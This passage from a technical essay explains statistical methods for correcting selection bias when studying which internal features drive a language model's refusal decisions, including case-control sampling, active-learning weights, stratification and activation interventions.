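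Correction is harder when the regression has the wrong form, such as when it lacks an interaction. There are then no true weights to find, so the natural target is the fit that all the data would give. A logistic regression on all the data sets its coefficients so that the errors, y minus the predicted probability, sum to zero when multiplied by any feature. Local case-control sampling reproduces this balance by keeping requests with larger errors more often. If the pilot model is already the best fit, the new regression predicts a probability of one half for every kept request, so each error is plus or minus one half. A request's error in the full data then affects how often it is kept instead of the size of its error in the sample, and the errors balance in the sample exactly when they balance in the full data. In the oatmeal example, the method would therefore give the whole population's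 coefficient, not the reversed one from equal sampling.

This argument holds only if the pilot model approaches the best fit as the data grow. Fithian and Hastie suggest fitting one to a first sample with equal numbers of cases and controls, weighted by inverse selection probabilities. If the pilot model stays wrong as the data grow and the regression has the wrong form, the method is biased, and the remedy is again to weight each kept input by one over its chance of selection. Han and colleagues add that with more than two outcomes, their version is biased whenever the regression has the wrong form, even if the pilot model is good. That would affect a study that sorts responses into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

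If the regression has the right form and the pilot model is accurate and comes from separate data, the estimates have exactly twice the variance they would have with the full sample. In the full fit, a request with refusal probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p). The sampling keeps that request with probability 2p(1 − p), and a kept request contributes ¼, the most a yes-or-no outcome can. The expected contribution is therefore ½p(1 − p), half the original information for every request, however small the sample. Multiplying all the selection probabilities by c, and giving extra weight to requests whose probability would exceed 1, lowers the factor from 2 to 1 + 1/c. With c = 5, the variance is 20% above the full sample's, and if the model is sure about most inputs, the sample is about three times as large as with c = 1.

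In a simulation with 50 features and a correct model, Fithian and Hastie's sample held about 1/200 of the data and was about 100 times as efficient as uniform sampling. In another simulation, where the model had the wrong form, local case-control sampling had a squared bias of 0.005 and a variance of 0.025. Weighted case-control sampling had a squared bias of 0.023 and a variance of 0.16, and the unweighted version had 0.15 and 0.043, although both used about twice as many cases in the final fit as local case-control sampling did.

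Local case-control sampling corrects one regression, not the whole sample. Features still trade off against each other among the kept requests, so a researcher who wants their correlations has to weight the sample. The method also can't do better than the full data when a relevant feature is missing. If two features have equal weight and the researcher records only one, a logistic regression on all requests recovers about half of that feature's weight, because the unrecorded one acts as noise. Local case-control sampling would recover the same half, while keeping only requests in the band from −1 to 1 recovers about 4%.

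### Lessons from active learning

The same problem occurs in *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that a person will label. A popular early strategy was to choose examples near the current decision boundary. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (van Tulder and Loog, 2022) illustrates how this can fail with the *missed cluster problem*, which it credits to Dasgupta and Hsu. If the first few labels come from two groups in the middle of the data, the algorithm draws a boundary between them and keeps selecting examples close to it. It never selects examples from groups further away, so it misses a better boundary. For the same reason, analysing only the inputs a model is unsure about misses a decisive feature outside that band.

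Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, replaced the fixed rule with random selection. Their algorithm gives each new example a probability p of being labelled and weights every labelled example by 1/p. Some earlier algorithms could settle on the wrong answer even with unlimited labels. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that theirs converges on the best available predictor if p never falls below some fixed positive value, p_min. The guarantee weakens quickly as p_min shrinks. In the worst case, the algorithm needs 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary learning, which is 800 times as many when p_min is 5%.

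Weighting corrects the averages, but van Tulder and Loog point out that a rarely sampled region still has few examples, each with a large influence. They constructed data with two dense clusters and a ring of outliers around them, and found that one type of classifier did worse with the weighted active sample than with a random one, often because of a single heavily weighted outlier. The effect was hard to produce deliberately, and two linear classifiers were unaffected. But their broader argument, that a sample chosen for one purpose has few examples of some kinds of input, also applies to interpretability, where a later study may need exactly those inputs.

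Farquhar and colleagues extended the correction to algorithms that draw from a fixed pool without putting examples back. The chances then change after every draw, so plain weights of 1/p are no longer right. If the algorithm will draw M examples from a pool of N, and the m-th example had a chance q of being drawn at that point, their preferred weight is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

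An example that had the uniform chance of being drawn gets a weight of 1. With N = 10,000 and M = 500, a first draw that had twice the uniform chance gets a weight of about 0.52, and one that had half the uniform chance gets 1.95. A researcher who decides independently at random whether to include each request doesn't need this formula.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction removed the bias from estimates of a fixed model's error and, in linear regression, also produced better models. But for neural networks that classify images, training on the same examples with the corrected weights gave similar or slightly worse results. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its error look too small, while active learning picks hard examples, which makes the error look too large. The correction removes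 only the second bias, so it no longer offsets the first.

An analysis of ambiguous inputs still needs correcting despite this result. Training succeeds if the network predicts well, even if that is because two errors offset each other. In a study of what drives refusals, the estimated correlation or weight is itself the result, and there is no reason to expect another error to cancel the bias in it. These studies also usually fit regressions with few coefficients relative to the number of inputs, so they are more like the linear models that benefited from the correction. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the correction for evaluating a trained model, which is also what an interpretability study examines. Their result about training might apply to a large, flexible probe trained on selected activations, but only to how well the probe predicts.

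Later work has mostly followed that recommendation. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine Farquhar and colleagues' weights with easily obtained predictions, and report more accurate estimates of model error in regression and image classification. They mix in some uniform sampling so that every example can be drawn, and doubling the smallest guaranteed chance of selection halves their upper limit on the variance. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) reports low-error estimates for language models after reducing the computation needed to decide which examples to label. Both studies estimate a model's average loss and don't test the correction on features inside a model, where the quantities of interest are covariances.

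### Reversing the covariance formula

If the clear inputs' features are gone but their scores survive, the researcher can run the Pearson–Lawley formula backwards. The formula keeps its form, with the kept inputs and all inputs changing places and 1/k replacing k:

cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = cov′(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + (1/k − 1) cov′(Xᵢ, S) cov′(Xⱼ, S)/var′(S)

The dashes mark quantities measured among the kept inputs. In the detection example, two features had a correlation of 0.10 across all requests and −0.28 in the band. Within the band, their covariance was −0.196, and each had a covariance of 0.045 with the score. With k at 0.021, the second term is 0.296, and adding it to −0.196 gives the original 0.10.

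In practice the reconstructed correlation is very uncertain, because the formula multiplies small quantities by a large number, 1/k − 1. With 987 kept requests, each covariance of 0.045 has a standard error of about 0.015. If both were one standard error too high, the correlation would come out at 0.27, and if both were one too low, it would come out at −0.08. A wider band helps because it makes the multiplier smaller. 1/k − 1 is about 47 for this band but about 6 for the middle half of the scores.

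The assumptions are also harder to defend in this direction. The formula must still include everything the selection used, and Lawley's two conditions on the features' averages and variances must now hold outside the band, where there are no features left to check.

The formula can't restore missing features. For the nerve-agent feature, which has no covariance with anything in the band, it returns zero for the full population. It also returns zero for the influence of a gated feature that has no effect near the threshold.

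### Analysing the full range in strata

A researcher who has all the inputs can divide them into groups, called *strata*, and analyse each one separately. This shows where a feature matters, which a single average hides. Dividing by decision score is the obvious choice, but it can mislead in two ways.

Each score stratum is a band, so it creates its own false dependence. In the example with a true correlation of 0.10, narrow strata have correlations of about −0.28 all along the range, so averaging them would reproduce the bias even with complete data. The correct method is to average the covariances within the strata, which gives about −0.20, and add the covariance between the strata's averages, which is about +0.30. A study of a single band lacks this second part.

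Stratifying by score can also hide a gated feature. In the earlier example, asking for exact quantities raises the score by 3 only when the evidence of harm is at least 5. Among requests with that much evidence of harm, those that ask for quantities score between 5 and 6, and the rest score between 2 and 3. The two groups never share a narrow score stratum, so they can't be compared within one. Stratifying by the evidence of harm instead makes the comparison possible. Strata work best when they are based on something that the feature under study doesn't affect.

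Going back to the full range of inputs brings back the confounding that motivated the filter, so the inputs need to be matched on something else, and topic is often a good choice. Comparing refused and answered requests within each topic, such as bombs, chemistry or lock-picking, controls for topic without holding the score fixed. This won't help with topics on which the model always refuses, and it leaves differences in tone or length.

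Counting refusals is inefficient in strata where the model is sure, because its decisions hardly vary there. Reading the log-odds directly avoids this problem, since a rise from 5 to 6 is as easy to measure as a rise from 0 to 1. This removes much of the statistical reason for analysing only the unsure inputs. When only sampled decisions are available, the researcher has to divide a limited number of samples among the strata. *Neyman allocation*, a classical rule named in the title of *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), gives each stratum a share proportional to its size times its standard deviation.

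For instance, suppose 500 requests have refusal probabilities near one half, 5,000 near 1% and 4,500 near 99%. The standard deviation of a single decision is about 0.5 in the first stratum and 0.1 in the other two. Under the rule, a sample of 975 requests for estimating the overall refusal rate would include about 203, 406 and 366 from the three strata. The sampling rate is about five times higher for the ambiguous requests than for the others, but about four fifths of the sample are still clear cases.

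### Assigning attributes at random

The researcher can also write new requests instead of correcting a sample of existing ones. A coin toss decides each attribute, such as whether the request names a weapon, asks for instructions or states a purpose. Random assignment makes the attributes independent of one another and of the topic, which removes the confounding that motivated the filter. It creates no false dependence as long as the researcher keeps every result.

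In the example with two yes-or-no features, a fully randomised set contains equal numbers of requests with neither feature, each feature alone, and both. The model refuses 1% of requests with neither feature, 38% of those with only one and 97% of those with both. Naming a weapon therefore raises the refusal rate by 37 percentage points for requests that don't ask for instructions and by 59 for those that do, an average of 48.

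If the researcher discards the clear results after the experiment, only requests with exactly one attribute remain, so the attributes have a correlation of −1. The model refuses 38% of the remaining requests that name a weapon and 38% of those that ask for instructions, so naming a weapon seems to have no effect. The coin tosses made the attributes independent, but the filter undoes this randomisation because it selects requests by their score, which partly depends on the attributes.

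Filtering requests *before* randomizing the attribute avoids the bias. A researcher interested in close calls can choose base requests that score near the threshold, randomly add or withhold an attribute, and keep all the results, including those that end up far from the threshold. Random assignment makes the added attribute independent of everything in the base request. The result applies only to edits of borderline requests, so a feature that acts only on strongly harmful requests will still appear to have no effect.

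Randomised requests have other limits. The average effect depends on the mixture of combinations the researcher chose, so estimating the effect for real traffic requires weighting the combinations by how often people send them. Some combinations may read strangely, such as a pancake recipe with a nerve agent in it. The experiment also shows how the wording affects the decision, but not which of the model's internal features are responsible. Replacing "bread" with "rifle", for example, may change the model's weapon feature, its feature for metal parts and several others together.

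### Changing one internal feature

The researcher can separate the internal features by changing one of them directly while the model is running, for example by adding to the activations along one direction, and then measuring the decision score again. Like the interventions that Martin and Haufe simulated, this works because setting a feature's value cuts it off from its usual causes. If nothing else in the request changes, other features can't influence it through their links with it.

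In the toy model, raising the weapon feature by one unit raises the score by the feature's full weight in every request, inside or outside the band. Intervening on the feature therefore recovers its true effect, even if the researcher hasn't measured the other features and all the requests are ambiguous. Interventions also identify features that correlate with refusal without affecting the score, such as the feature for metal-part words.

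Experiments on uncertain inputs can only partly correct for features that are missing from those inputs. Switching on a nerve-agent feature in borderline requests shows its effect, but the researcher has to know that the feature exists, which requires looking at clear inputs at some point. A gated feature, which has an effect only under certain conditions, has to be tested on inputs that meet those conditions.

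Filtering the results is as harmful here as with randomised wording. Suppose a researcher takes requests with scores spread evenly from −1 to 1, raises the score of a random half by 1 through some feature, and then keeps only the runs that still score between −1 and 1. The changed requests score between 0 and 2, so the filter keeps only those between 0 and 1. These average 0.5, compared with 0 for the unchanged requests, so the apparent effect is half the true one. A change of 2 or more would leave no changed requests to compare.

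The main risk specific to interventions is that they can put the network in a state that no real input produces, even if the new value is ordinary by itself. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, raising one by two standard deviations while holding the other fixed moves it by about 4.6 times its standard deviation among inputs that share the other feature's value. The model's response may then show how it handles an impossible input rather than how it uses the feature. Making smaller changes reduces the risk, and so does copying the feature's value from a real and otherwise similar request. A change of the same size in a random direction is a useful comparison, since any large disturbance might alter the decision.

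Changing a feature in an early layer also affects later features, so the measured effect includes those downstream changes. Holding the later features fixed would measure only the effect that doesn't pass through them. The measurement can also make a concept look less important than it is if the autoencoder has absorbed part of that concept into another latent. For example, if a rifle latent has absorbed part of the weapon concept, dampening the weapon latent leaves that part active.

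Randomising the wording keeps the inputs readable, and intervening on the model's internals identifies the feature, so the two methods complement each other. The table shows which of the three harms caused by a band each remedy addresses.

| Remedy | False dependence between features | Distorted link with the decision | Missing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling clear inputs at a known rate, with weights | Removes it | Restores the full-sample estimate, with more noise | Recovers them, unless they are rare |
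| Local case-control sampling | Leaves it, unless weighted | Restores the full-sample logistic fit, given a good pilot model | Recovers their place in that fit |
| Reversing the Pearson–Lawley formula | Removes it if the assumptions hold | Restores it roughly; very noisy for narrow bands | No help |
| Full range in strata | Removes it if the strata are recombined correctly | Restores it and shows where it varies | Recovers them, including gated features if the strata don't depend on the feature |
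| Random attributes, keeping every result | Prevents it | Measures the effect of wording, not of one internal feature | Finds only attributes the researcher varies |
| Changing one internal feature | Leaves it, but the estimate no longer depends on it | Measures the effect directly, if the altered state is realistic | Finds only features the researcher knows to switch on, where their gates are open |
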